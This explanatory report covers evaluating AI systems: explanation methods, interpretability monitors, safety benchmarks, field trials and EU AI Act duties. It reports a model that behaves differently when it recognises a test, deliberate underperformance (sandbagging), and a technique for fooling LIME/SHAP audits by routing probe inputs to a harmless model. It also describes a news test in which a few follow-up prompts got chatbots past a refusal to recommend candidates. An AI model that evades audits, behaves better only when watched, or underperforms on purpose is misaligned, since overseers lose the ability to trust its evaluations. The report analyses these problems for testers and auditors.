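Those shortcuts were hard to find even though nobody had tried to hide them, and a dishonest developer can make them harder to find. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, explain a model by altering an input many times and recording how the output changes. Many of the altered records don't resemble any real person, for example a record of a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

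Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). Their system uses a detector to route real records to a biased model and the altered records produced by the explanation method to a harmless one. The explanation then mostly describes the harmless model, so race can rank low in it even if race determines every real decision.

An auditor can still find this bias by comparing the real decisions across groups, because the biased model made them. The attack is therefore a strong reason not to accept an explanation in place of the error rates and selection rates described earlier. *SHLIME* (2025) tries to foil the attack, using Slack and colleagues' results on the COMPAS data as its reference. Even a successful defence of this kind would be little evidence of protection against other attacks.

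### When clinicians see the warning

Sometimes an explanation points to the fault and its users still follow the model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised test of this with physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some patients they also saw an AI prediction, which sometimes came from a deliberately biased model. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw heat-map explanations with the predictions and 231 did not.

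Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Healthcare Dive reports how the models changed that figure:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | about −9 |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost because of the biased model, a gain that was not statistically significant. A small benefit is still possible, but even if the 2.3-point gain is real, about four fifths of the loss remained.

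The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations were therefore not at fault. A clinician still had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant, conclude that the prediction was unreliable, and set it aside. The study does not show which step failed. It also used written cases in a survey, and clinicians might be more careful, or more hurried, with real patients.

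Newer evidence suggests that explanations add little to the accuracy of doctors who already see a model's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not significant, and because the heat maps came last, practice could explain part of it. In another of the eight, researchers randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to see one of three kinds of explanation. One kind showed how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The people who saw it understood and trusted the model more, and were more satisfied, than those who saw the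 other kinds. But more trust helps only if the model is reliable, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study trusted a biased model too much.

The best format may also depend on the user. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a comparison of four ways to present a skin diagnosis: confidence alone, similar images, heat maps, and plain-language explanations from a language model. The benefits and risks varied with the user's expertise. A hospital would therefore need to test explanations on the staff who will use them, including in cases where the model is wrong.

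### Using explanations to decide what to test

Explanations can be more useful to a tester who has time to follow up a suspicion than to a doctor deciding on one patient. Moayeri's dissertation, *Trust through Transparency* (2025), uses a model's internal features to search whole image collections for shortcuts. A person looks at the images that most strongly activate a feature and decides whether the feature represents the object itself or something that often accompanies it, such as the water around an otter. The tester then sorts the otter images by the strength of the water feature and compares the classifier's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking.

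An explanation that highlights the water around an otter can prompt a tester to check the system's accuracy on otters on land. If accuracy is much lower there, the tester has found a fault before a user does. A false alarm leads to only one unnecessary test, so even an unreliable explanation method can be worth using in this way. However, the image collection must include some otters on land, and the tester must recognise that water often appears with otters but is not part of the animal. Such a distinction is easy to make with otters but much harder with subtle textures in a medical scan.

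### Checking whether a model still takes the same steps

A more ambitious use of interpretability is to predict individual errors. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a model must be following some systematic procedure if it reliably answers a type of question correctly. If the model stops following that procedure on an unfamiliar question, its answer is more likely to be wrong. The paper's main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the steps of the procedure still take place inside the model.

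One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. The procedure has two intermediate results: whether the price is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one. The answer is yes only if both are true. The method has five steps:

1. Locate each intermediate result inside the model. The researchers run the model on two questions and copy part of its internal values from one run into the other. They search for the part that, when copied, changes the answer as the procedure predicts.
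2. Collect familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Give the model an altered question, for example with a lira sign in place of the dollar sign, and record its internal values for one intermediate result.
4. Copy those values into the model while it answers a familiar question, and compare its answer with the one the procedure predicts.
5. Repeat this with other familiar questions and average the results. A low average suggests that the model's answer to the altered question is wrong.

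Suppose the altered question is whether a price of 6 lira is between 8 and 15 lira. The price is below the lower limit, so the first intermediate result should be "no". The tester copies the model's internal values for that result into its processing of a familiar question, whether $7 is between $5 and $10, which the model normally answers "yes". If the model made the lira comparison correctly, the copied "no" should change the answer to "no". If the answer stays "yes", the model probably did not make the comparison properly, and its answer about the lira price is suspect.

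Huang and colleagues scored each method by its AUC-ROC, called AUC in the chest-tube case. Here it is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. They compared their method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained on internal values from right and wrong answers. The table shows the results for the price question.

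| Method | Familiar questions | Currency changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best of the three methods on familiar questions but no better than confidence after the change, so a tester who compared them only on familiar data would have chosen the wrong one. Across five tasks with ten kinds of alteration, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC on altered questions by 13.84% over earlier methods and performed best on eight of the ten alterations. Most of the experiments used one open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

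The gains were largest where researchers already understood the procedure. In a task where the model must name the person who receives an object, the method scored 0.997 after the names switched to another language, against 0.77 for confidence. The gain was smaller on exam questions from many subjects with distracting text added, at 0.81 against 0.77, because the researchers knew little more than how the model picks one of several options. In an instruction-following task with longer prompts, confidence was better, at 0.93 against 0.86.

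The method has limited practical value because researchers must know the procedure beforehand. Anyone can check a price question with simple arithmetic, without looking inside the model. When answers are hard to check, researchers usually don't know the procedure. Huang and colleagues reply that partial knowledge can be enough, as the exam questions suggest, and that automated tools may eventually propose procedures for researchers to test.

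The scores also come from test sets in which half the answers were wrong, whereas Llama got only 9% of the price questions wrong after the currency changed. A method with an AUC-ROC of 0.86 might catch 75% of the errors while flagging 20% of the right answers. In 1,000 such questions, it would flag about 68 of the 90 errors and 182 of the 910 right answers, so nearly three quarters of its warnings would be false. That may be acceptable if a second check takes little effort, but not if a specialist must review each warning.

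### A contest in predicting failure

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* applies the same idea to much harder mathematics. Each case consists of an olympiad problem, a model that has solved it, and a kind of change to the problem. The entrant's program must predict whether the model will also solve the changed versions. The organisers label a case as not robust if the model fails on most of them.

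The organisers write each solution as a short program to produce the versions. In one problem, the model must find the length of a segment from the side lengths of a triangle. The program calculates the answer for any suitable side lengths, so the organisers can generate as many versions as they want. They report that such changes can systematically mislead even strong models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini-Pro. Half of the problems are new, which reduces the chance that a model has memorised the answer.

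Before the contest, the organisers tested two simple methods on one model with about eight billion parameters. A probe on the model's internal values was right in 58.37% of cases (±7.5), barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was clearly better, at 69.23% (±10.13), but because it relies on how uncertain the model was, a reader can learn little from it about why a solution would fail.

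The contest has a similar limitation. Its rules allow entrants to use any signal, including the probabilities of output words, so a high score would show that someone can predict failures but not necessarily that they understand them. The test is also small, with about 240 planned cases from 30 problems and at least eight models. If the cases were independent, guessing would score between about 44% and 56% in 95% of contests. The range is wider here because many cases share a problem or a model.

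The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026, and the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists a workshop for 11 December. No final results appear to be public yet.

### When the monitor fails too

If an internal signal predicts faults before release, an operator may want to keep watching it afterwards. This works only if the signal still predicts faults when the inputs change. The probe in the price task did not. Huang and colleagues also found that many internal features predicted correct answers on familiar questions, but few still did on altered ones. Those few were mostly features that the model used to produce its answer.

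Even a feature that the model uses can lose influence while still working as a monitor. The GPT-2 experiment described earlier found features that each responded to one person's name. Munigety tested ten of them as monitors, and every one perfectly separated prompts where its name was the right answer from prompts without the name. All ten still did so after the sentences were reworded, with an AUC of 1.00. But after the rewording, deleting a feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.42 in raw scores, down from 0.89. For the name Sid, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

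Whether this matters depends on how the operator uses the feature. The monitor can still show whether the model is processing a name as well as it did before. But if a developer switches off a feature linked to a harmful output to prevent that output, the block could stop working on reworded requests while the monitor's readings look normal. The developer therefore has to repeat the deletion test on shifted data.

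An alarm can also get worse while the monitor's AUC stays perfect. AUC depends only on how a monitor ranks cases, while an alarm goes off at a fixed cut-off. If a change in wording raises the readings for every prompt, the ranking stays the same but harmless prompts pass the cut-off more often. In a separate test of alarms built from these features, Munigety found that the false positive rate doubled under each kind of shift.

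New cases may also activate features that nobody is monitoring. When Munigety used eight names that had not appeared in the original prompts, the strongest feature for each name was one of three outside the original ten, so a monitor limited to those ten would have missed it.

The choice of what to monitor can reduce these problems. The two features that responded most exclusively to their own names, those for Sid and Eve, had the two smallest effects on the answer, so the most striking feature is not necessarily the best one to monitor. An attention head, a larger component that moves information between words, was much more stable. Transferring its output from one prompt to another had almost the same effect after the rewording as before (0.96 against 1.02, where 1 means that it fully restores the model's preference for the right name). These results come from one small, old model and a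 single task. For current models, Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether methods that study internal mechanisms are good enough to catch the important failures that behavioural tests miss. They also list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of using these methods.

No internal monitor can detect a change entirely outside the model. In the earlier example, the right answers for a segment reverse but the inputs and the model stay the same, so every value inside the model does too. Counterfactual simulation would show each step of the old procedure still in place and predict a correct answer, because it assumes that the task has not changed.

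## What does a test score say about harm in use?

Suppose a chatbot refuses 98% of the dangerous requests in a test. Anyone deciding whether to use it wants to know how much harm the other 2% will do, and the score answers that question only with the help of five assumptions:

1. The test measures the intended property.
2. The test cases resemble the requests people make in use.
3. The tested system is the one people will use.
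4. The system behaves the same way in tests as in use.
5. Someone can work out how much harm the failures cause.

The conclusion depends on all five assumptions. If a buyer were 90% sure of each, and the five were independent, the buyer could be only 59% sure that all of them held.

### Whether a safety test measures safety

The first assumption concerns construct validity. Mukundan and colleagues give an example where it is high. Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs on the retina. In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues tested a program on retinal photographs and compared its answers with those of eye specialists. The score had a clear meaning because the program and the specialists were checking the photographs for the same visible condition.

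Safety has no such reference standard. Benchmark developers choose a set of prompts to represent it and reduce the model's responses to a number, such as a refusal rate. Either step can make the score a poor measure of safety. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a developer could report progress on safety when the model has only become more capable.

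The review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues, cited earlier for its findings on misuse tests, gives an idea of how common such problems are. They searched major conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness, along with a preprint archive, for papers that mentioned a benchmark and a term such as safety, privacy or bias. They read the papers in batches until they stopped finding new kinds of problem, after about 160 benchmarks, then added 50 more to make sure. Another author checked each classification.

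As described earlier, 81% of the benchmarks relied on known risks and 79% on pass-or-fail rates. The team also found that 68% tested isolated exchanges instead of whole conversations, and only 38% tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Only five benchmarks covered risks that other researchers had documented but safety testers tend to overlook, such as distribution shift.

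Reading until nothing new turns up is a good way to find kinds of problems, but it doesn't produce a random sample, so the percentages could be different across all safety benchmarks or among the few that developers use most. Testing for a known risk is legitimate, but a good result on such a test isn't evidence of safety in general.

### Why more data may not settle what a score means

More test cases can make a score more precise without making its meaning any clearer. Mukundan and colleagues show why with a short piece of mathematics. Let o stand for everything a tester can observe and z for the hidden reason behind it. An explanation is then a rule q(z|o), which gives the probability of each hidden reason for a given observation. Together with the observed data, it implies:

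p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z|o)

For any observation, the probabilities q(z|o) add up to 1, so summing p(o, z) over all the hidden reasons gives p(o), whichever explanation the tester started with. All the explanations therefore fit the observations perfectly, and a tester cannot tell which is true even with unlimited data of the same kind, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an epidemic in which 1,000 recorded cases could mean 2,000 infections, of which doctors detected half, or 10,000, of which they detected a tenth. A safety test can have the same problem. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a test. It may be responding to the harm or to phrasing that the test happens to use, and another ten thousand prompts in the same style would not show which. Rewording the prompts would help, because the model should keep refusing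 if it responds to harm and start answering if it responds to style. Accuracy on the line leaves a similar ambiguity, since models with and without a shortcut can both follow the line.

Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. It applies when nothing restricts the possible explanations, but knowing how a developer trained the model may rule some out. It also concerns explanations more than forecasts. If future requests came from the same source as the test prompts, a buyer could predict the refusal rate without knowing why the model refuses. The reason matters when conditions change, because explanations that fit the same test results can then predict different behaviour.

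Some uses are acceptable under every remaining explanation. For example, if a nurse checks each answer before a patient sees it, a hospital may not need to know which explanation is right. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to justify such reasoning for each use, in a document they call a Validity Case.

### From a failure rate to a number of failures

Even a valid test gives only a failure rate, and the number of failures in use also depends on how often the tested kind of case occurs. If two tools fail at the same rate on requests about drug doses, but one receives many more of these requests, that tool will produce more failures.

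| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on these requests | 2% | 2% |
| How common they are | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Number in ten million requests | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| **Failures** | **2,000** | **20** |

Yu and colleagues apply the same calculation to published scores:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and each category's share of real requests comes from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, refused 82.6% of the test's requests for sexual content and 84.7% of those involving violence or extremism, so it looked about equally safe in both categories. But sexual content made up 5.93% of real requests, and violence or extremism 0.79%. The estimated frequencies of harmful answers were therefore 1.03% and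 0.12% of all requests, a ratio of more than eight to one.

This estimate assumes that the real requests in a category are like the test prompts, which is doubtful. Someone who mentions self-harm to a chatbot may be looking for help, and refusing could be worse than answering. WildChat's users may also differ from other people. Yu and colleagues acknowledge sampling bias in the data and intend the results only as rough orders of magnitude.

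The shares can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations, about 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a share of more than 5% on Election Day. With the same error rate on election questions, Claude would have made about ten times as many election errors per million conversations that day, an increase that a test score from September would not have shown.

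Estimates for rare requests are less certain. Anthropic found that about 0.002% of conversations in the September sample broke its election rules. If this is a simple count, it represents five conversations out of 250,000, and given sampling error alone, the true share could be between about 0.0006% and 0.005%.

### When a test finds no failures

A system that passes every test case may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes n independent, representative cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

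(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million cases without a failure.

Claude 3 Sonnet refused every prompt about self-harm, so Yu and colleagues estimate its frequency of harmful answers in that category as zero. The other models' scores in the category are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test had 90 such prompts. If so, Claude 3 Sonnet could still fail on up to 3.3% of similar requests. Requests about self-harm made up 0.05% of WildChat, so the upper limit is about 17 harmful answers per million requests.

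The 3/n rule fails if the cases are not independent. Ninety prompts that reword the same ten ideas provide much less evidence than ninety unrelated ones. The cases also have to come from actual use, but a random sample of requests will usually miss rare kinds. For tool B above, a sample of 300 requests has a 3% chance of including one about drug doses. The developer would have to test those requests separately and multiply their failure rate by how common they are.

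### Putting a price on failures

Counting failures treats them all as equally bad. If each of tool A's 2,000 failures costs someone $10 and each of tool B's 20 costs $10,000, the totals are $20,000 and $200,000. B then does ten times as much damage with a hundredth of the failures. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third factor:

expected harm = failure rate × how often such cases occur × severity

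They illustrate the formula by estimating what copyright violations would cost a chatbot company with 1,000 daily users who each make ten requests.

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Failure rate on copyright requests with known jailbreaks | 0.6% |
| Share of real requests that use a jailbreak | 1% |
| Share of violations that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% |
| Requests per year | 3.65 million |
| Typical court award | $31,591 |

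The product is about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round each factor before multiplying, which gives about $10,000.

Both figures are sensitive to the last factor. The court awards in their data, from 202 US cases, typically range from $345 to $2.9 million. Replacing $31,591 with the ends of that range gives annual costs of about $150 and $1.3 million. An expected cost should also use the average award, which a few enormous awards can pull far above the typical one. If the awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected cost is closer to $180,000.

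Other factors may be too high, such as the share of violations that lead to lawsuits. Yu and colleagues estimated this share by dividing the number of US copyright suits by the number of takedown notices, which are formal requests to remove copied material from the internet. But copyright owners will rarely learn what a chatbot wrote in a private conversation, so most violations would never even lead to a notice.

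Some researchers doubt that this kind of calculation suits AI. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe, who argues that AI failures come from complicated interactions between people and systems, which multiplying separate probabilities can obscure. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins. This reply is reasonable for comparing risks but less reassuring for a harm that spreads, since they note that doubling the failures on extremist requests could more than double the damage.

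A high failure rate can also be less alarming when the errors are not severe. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 100 emergency visits in which 42% of the summaries written by GPT-4 contained made-up information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, but the average potential harm was low. A hospital would still need to look for the few serious errors, because the average can be low even if a summary turned a possible drug reaction into an established allergy.

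### Whether people use the system that was tested

A chatbot on a company's website may combine a model with standing instructions, filters and a search tool, so a tester who accesses the model outside the website may be testing a different system. This difference was at issue in a dispute over voting information in November 2026.

In a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven AI products. McQue (2026) reported on the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers given in October on how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude was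 wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had used a developer interface for part of the study, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. A developer interface lets other companies' programs send requests to a model directly. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the interface against those on the website and found them comparable.

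Anthropic's objection is plausible, because its own tests of Mythos 5.1, described earlier, found that the website's safety instructions improved the handling of harmful requests. The nonprofit's reply addresses the objection directly, but it gives no figure for "comparable", and the comparison was internal. Either side could settle the matter by sending the same questions through both routes on the same day and publishing how often each gave wrong answers. Testers have known about this problem since at least 2024, when researchers who had tested election answers through developer interfaces acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* that these interfaces do not always match the websites.

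However, many people use Claude through other companies' products, which are built on the developer interface and may lack the website's safeguards, so the website is not the right comparison for everyone. The deployed system also changes over time. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated the website's instructions to improve answers to requests for voting advice, so a test from before the update may not describe the current chatbot.

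NPR's own test shows that conversation length also matters. All five chatbots it tried declined to recommend candidates when first asked. After two or three prompts, some of which said the user was in a hurry, four of them listed candidates who matched the user's stated views. A test with one question per conversation would have given all five a perfect score. OpenAI replied that NPR had set out to get a particular response and that most voters do not use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic said that only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude asked whom or what to vote for. These replies concern how common the problem is and don't refute the finding that the safeguard was easy to get around.

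The people who use a system can matter as much as its software. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Language models did well on the scenarios when tested without users. But people who consulted a model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual resources, and the two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. Some users left out important information or didn't follow good advice, and some models misunderstood what users wrote. A test of the model alone cannot detect these failures, because its questions already contain the necessary facts and nobody has to act on the answers.

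### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because the input looks like a test. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in use. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. The model's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), also reports more signs that it detected the evaluation. The improvement could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

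Suppose a model recognises 60% of test cases as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.4 × 5%, or 2%. If it never mistakes real work for a test, its rate in use is 5%, two and a half times the measured rate.

A model may write that a scenario looks artificial and still act as it would have otherwise. Even if its behaviour does change, the cause need not be a plan to deceive, because training on many artificial scenarios could teach a model to be careful in anything that resembles one. A model may also be influenced by recognising a test without mentioning it, because its written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, as the hint tests showed.

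To check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers can keep the task the same and change only the cues that make it look artificial, such as placeholder names or implausibly convenient files. If behaviour gets worse as the cues are removed, the original score was too favourable. If it stays the same, recognition is less likely to have raised the score, though the model may be responding to cues that the testers overlooked. Comparing the cases in which the model mentions a test with the rest is less informative, because those cases may differ in other ways. Unrealistic scenarios, for example, may be both easier to recognise and easier to handle well.

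Tests of dangerous abilities can mislead in the opposite way to refusal tests, where the problem is a model that behaves unusually well. Eriksson and colleagues describe research showing that developers can make a model underperform on chosen tests, which is known as sandbagging. A low score then makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

### Leaked questions and training to the test

A model can also score well because its training text included the test questions, which is called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's problems without memorisation, and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. Its score will be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100%, or 68%. The extra eight points will disappear when users give it problems it hasn't memorised.

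Testers can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on old questions with its scores on new ones of the same difficulty. They can also keep some questions private, although the model's developer may see them when testers send them to its service. Yu and colleagues recommend checking for leaked items and tracking the age of each test set, because this year's models may have been trained on questions that were new to last year's.

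Developers can also train a model specifically to score well on a test, as they can with a published list of attacks. They can do this without seeing the questions if they know the type, such as short, openly harmful requests, and train the model on thousands of similar ones. They have strong incentives to do so. Eriksson and colleagues note that companies use benchmark results to market their models, and cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single reasoning benchmark.

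Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks, which they found by following citations from well-known critiques. Their review is therefore a good guide to what can go wrong, but it cannot show how often. Some contamination may also matter little for decisions. If every model has seen the same questions and gained about the same from them, a buyer can still use the scores to choose between models, though not to estimate how often the chosen one will fail.

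### What a field trial adds

Researchers can avoid several of these assumptions by measuring outcomes directly. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In one, radiologists read the X-rays with help from an AI system. In the other, two radiologists read them without AI, which is the standard procedure. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) published the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*

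Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer.

A benchmark of archived X-rays could have measured how well the program ranked images, but not how radiologists would respond to its advice, how much reading time they would save, or what later happened to the women they sent home. To calculate the share of cancers that screening found, the researchers had to wait to see which women were diagnosed before their next screening. They also tested the system as it was actually used, with its real staff and patients.

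The trial enrolled its first participants in 2021, and its main results appeared almost five years later. It needed so many women because cancers diagnosed between screenings are rare. They occur in about two per 1,000 women, so each group of 53,000 would have only about 100 cases, and chance alone often produces a 12% difference between two counts of that size. A trial designed to detect a reduction in breast cancer deaths would have to be larger or run for longer.

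Mukundan and colleagues point out that random assignment shows what caused a difference within a trial, but not whether the researchers measured the right outcome. Finding more cancers at screening is a benefit only if earlier treatment helps those patients, and some screening finds cancers that would never have caused symptoms. The number of cancers found between screenings is therefore important, even though the result for that measure was inconclusive.

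A trial also tests a combination of software, staff and procedures, so the Swedish result does not show that the program could read X-rays without radiologists, or that a clinic with less experienced staff would see the same benefit. Mukundan and colleagues argue that applying a trial's result elsewhere requires explaining which differences between the two places matter.

Software updates create a similar difficulty. A screening program may change little during a trial, but Anthropic announced a successor to Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. A five-year trial of a chatbot would end with results for a model no longer in use. Experiments like the one by Bean and colleagues are a practical compromise because they measure whether real people reach the right conclusion. But they use invented scenarios, so they cannot show what happens to patients afterwards.

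## What do laws and standards require to be measured?

In *From technical to policy solutions*, a report from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez Martin (2020) described robustness and explainability as key elements of future AI regulation. They suggested assessing AI's effects on society in the way that European data protection law already assessed risks to privacy. They also wanted robustness tests that fit the setting in which people use a system, along with a record of known vulnerabilities and their remedies. For sensitive systems, they wanted developers to build in explainability from the start.

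The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, made robustness and interpretable output legal requirements. Most of these requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and medical devices. They fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops or sells the system, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

### Three articles of the AI Act

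Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must cover the accuracy and robustness that the provider tested for and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. The article does not require any test of whether explanations are faithful to the model, not even the randomisation check that some heat maps failed.

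The official text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings. The cybersecurity requirements separately cover defences against deliberate attacks, including tampering with training data and inputs crafted to cause mistakes. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if a program sends police to one neighbourhood, they will make more arrests there, and retraining the program on those arrests will lead it to send them back.

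None of these duties sets a numerical threshold. Providers must declare a system's accuracy and the metrics they used, but they choose the metrics. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks "as appropriate", but Article 15 does not require providers to use any particular one. In the chest-tube case, a developer could truthfully have declared an AUC of 0.87 without mentioning the 0.77 for patients without a tube.

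Article 72 requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime after sale, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the data must let the provider judge whether the system still complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 155* gives timely correction of faults as one purpose of monitoring, and adds that monitoring should, where relevant, include how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider of a sepsis model would still depend on hospitals to learn which patients had sepsis.

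### Later dates and exempt systems

The duties in Articles 13 and 15 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

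The Omnibus does not name Article 72 among the postponed provisions, but it postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the monitoring duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply. The Commission can no longer impose a binding template for monitoring plans, and must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers will be freer to fit their plans to their own organisation, though regulators may find the plans harder to compare.

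Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, and providers can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. For all other systems, only a significant design change ends the exemption. Drift often comes from changes in a system's environment, such as the change COVID-19 brought to the sepsis model's patients, and these would not end it.

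### The robustness standard that does not exist yet

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. The European Commission requested them from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, and its *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness among the standards' subjects. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a finished standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

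In 2025, the planned standard prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. That number now belongs to a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the new title and a summary of transparency requirements. DIN lists the draft, dated January 2027, with the same summary but still under the old title, so a provider who bought it for its title would get a document on another subject.

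Accuracy and robustness are now Parts 4 and 5 of the series. DIN dates the start of the robustness project to 4 August 2026, two days after the Act's robustness duty was originally due to apply. DIN listed no draft that month.

Other standards are further along. DIN took public comments on a draft about human oversight until 7 October 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists drafts on bias and cybersecurity and a finished standard on quality management, which concerns a company's procedures. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have tried to speed up the work with an exceptional measure that lets a standard skip its final vote if the earlier round of comments and voting goes well. The measure can't speed up a robustness standard until there is a draft to vote on.

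### How robust is robust enough?

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that the Act gives providers too little to test their systems against. They report that the only robustness standard the EU had adopted was an international overview of methods for neural networks. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which nobody could test. A later part of the same series of standards, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated as a draft, covers statistical methods but is also limited to neural networks.

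Tamponi and colleagues say that a tester first has to decide which aspect of performance needs to stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. Both decisions depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A self-driving car, for instance, needs protection from deliberate attacks, while a model that forecasts the spread of a virus may not.

They also compare a video filter for children with a program that detects shoplifters. The filter's designers should prefer blocking some harmless videos to showing a harmful one, while a shop may accept false alerts in order to catch most thieves. A single threshold for both would ignore this difference. Suppose a rule lets accuracy fall by up to five percentage points under changed conditions, and the filter sorts 1,000 videos, 100 of them harmful. The rule would allow 50 extra mistakes, even if all of them were harmful videos shown to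 children rather than harmless ones blocked.

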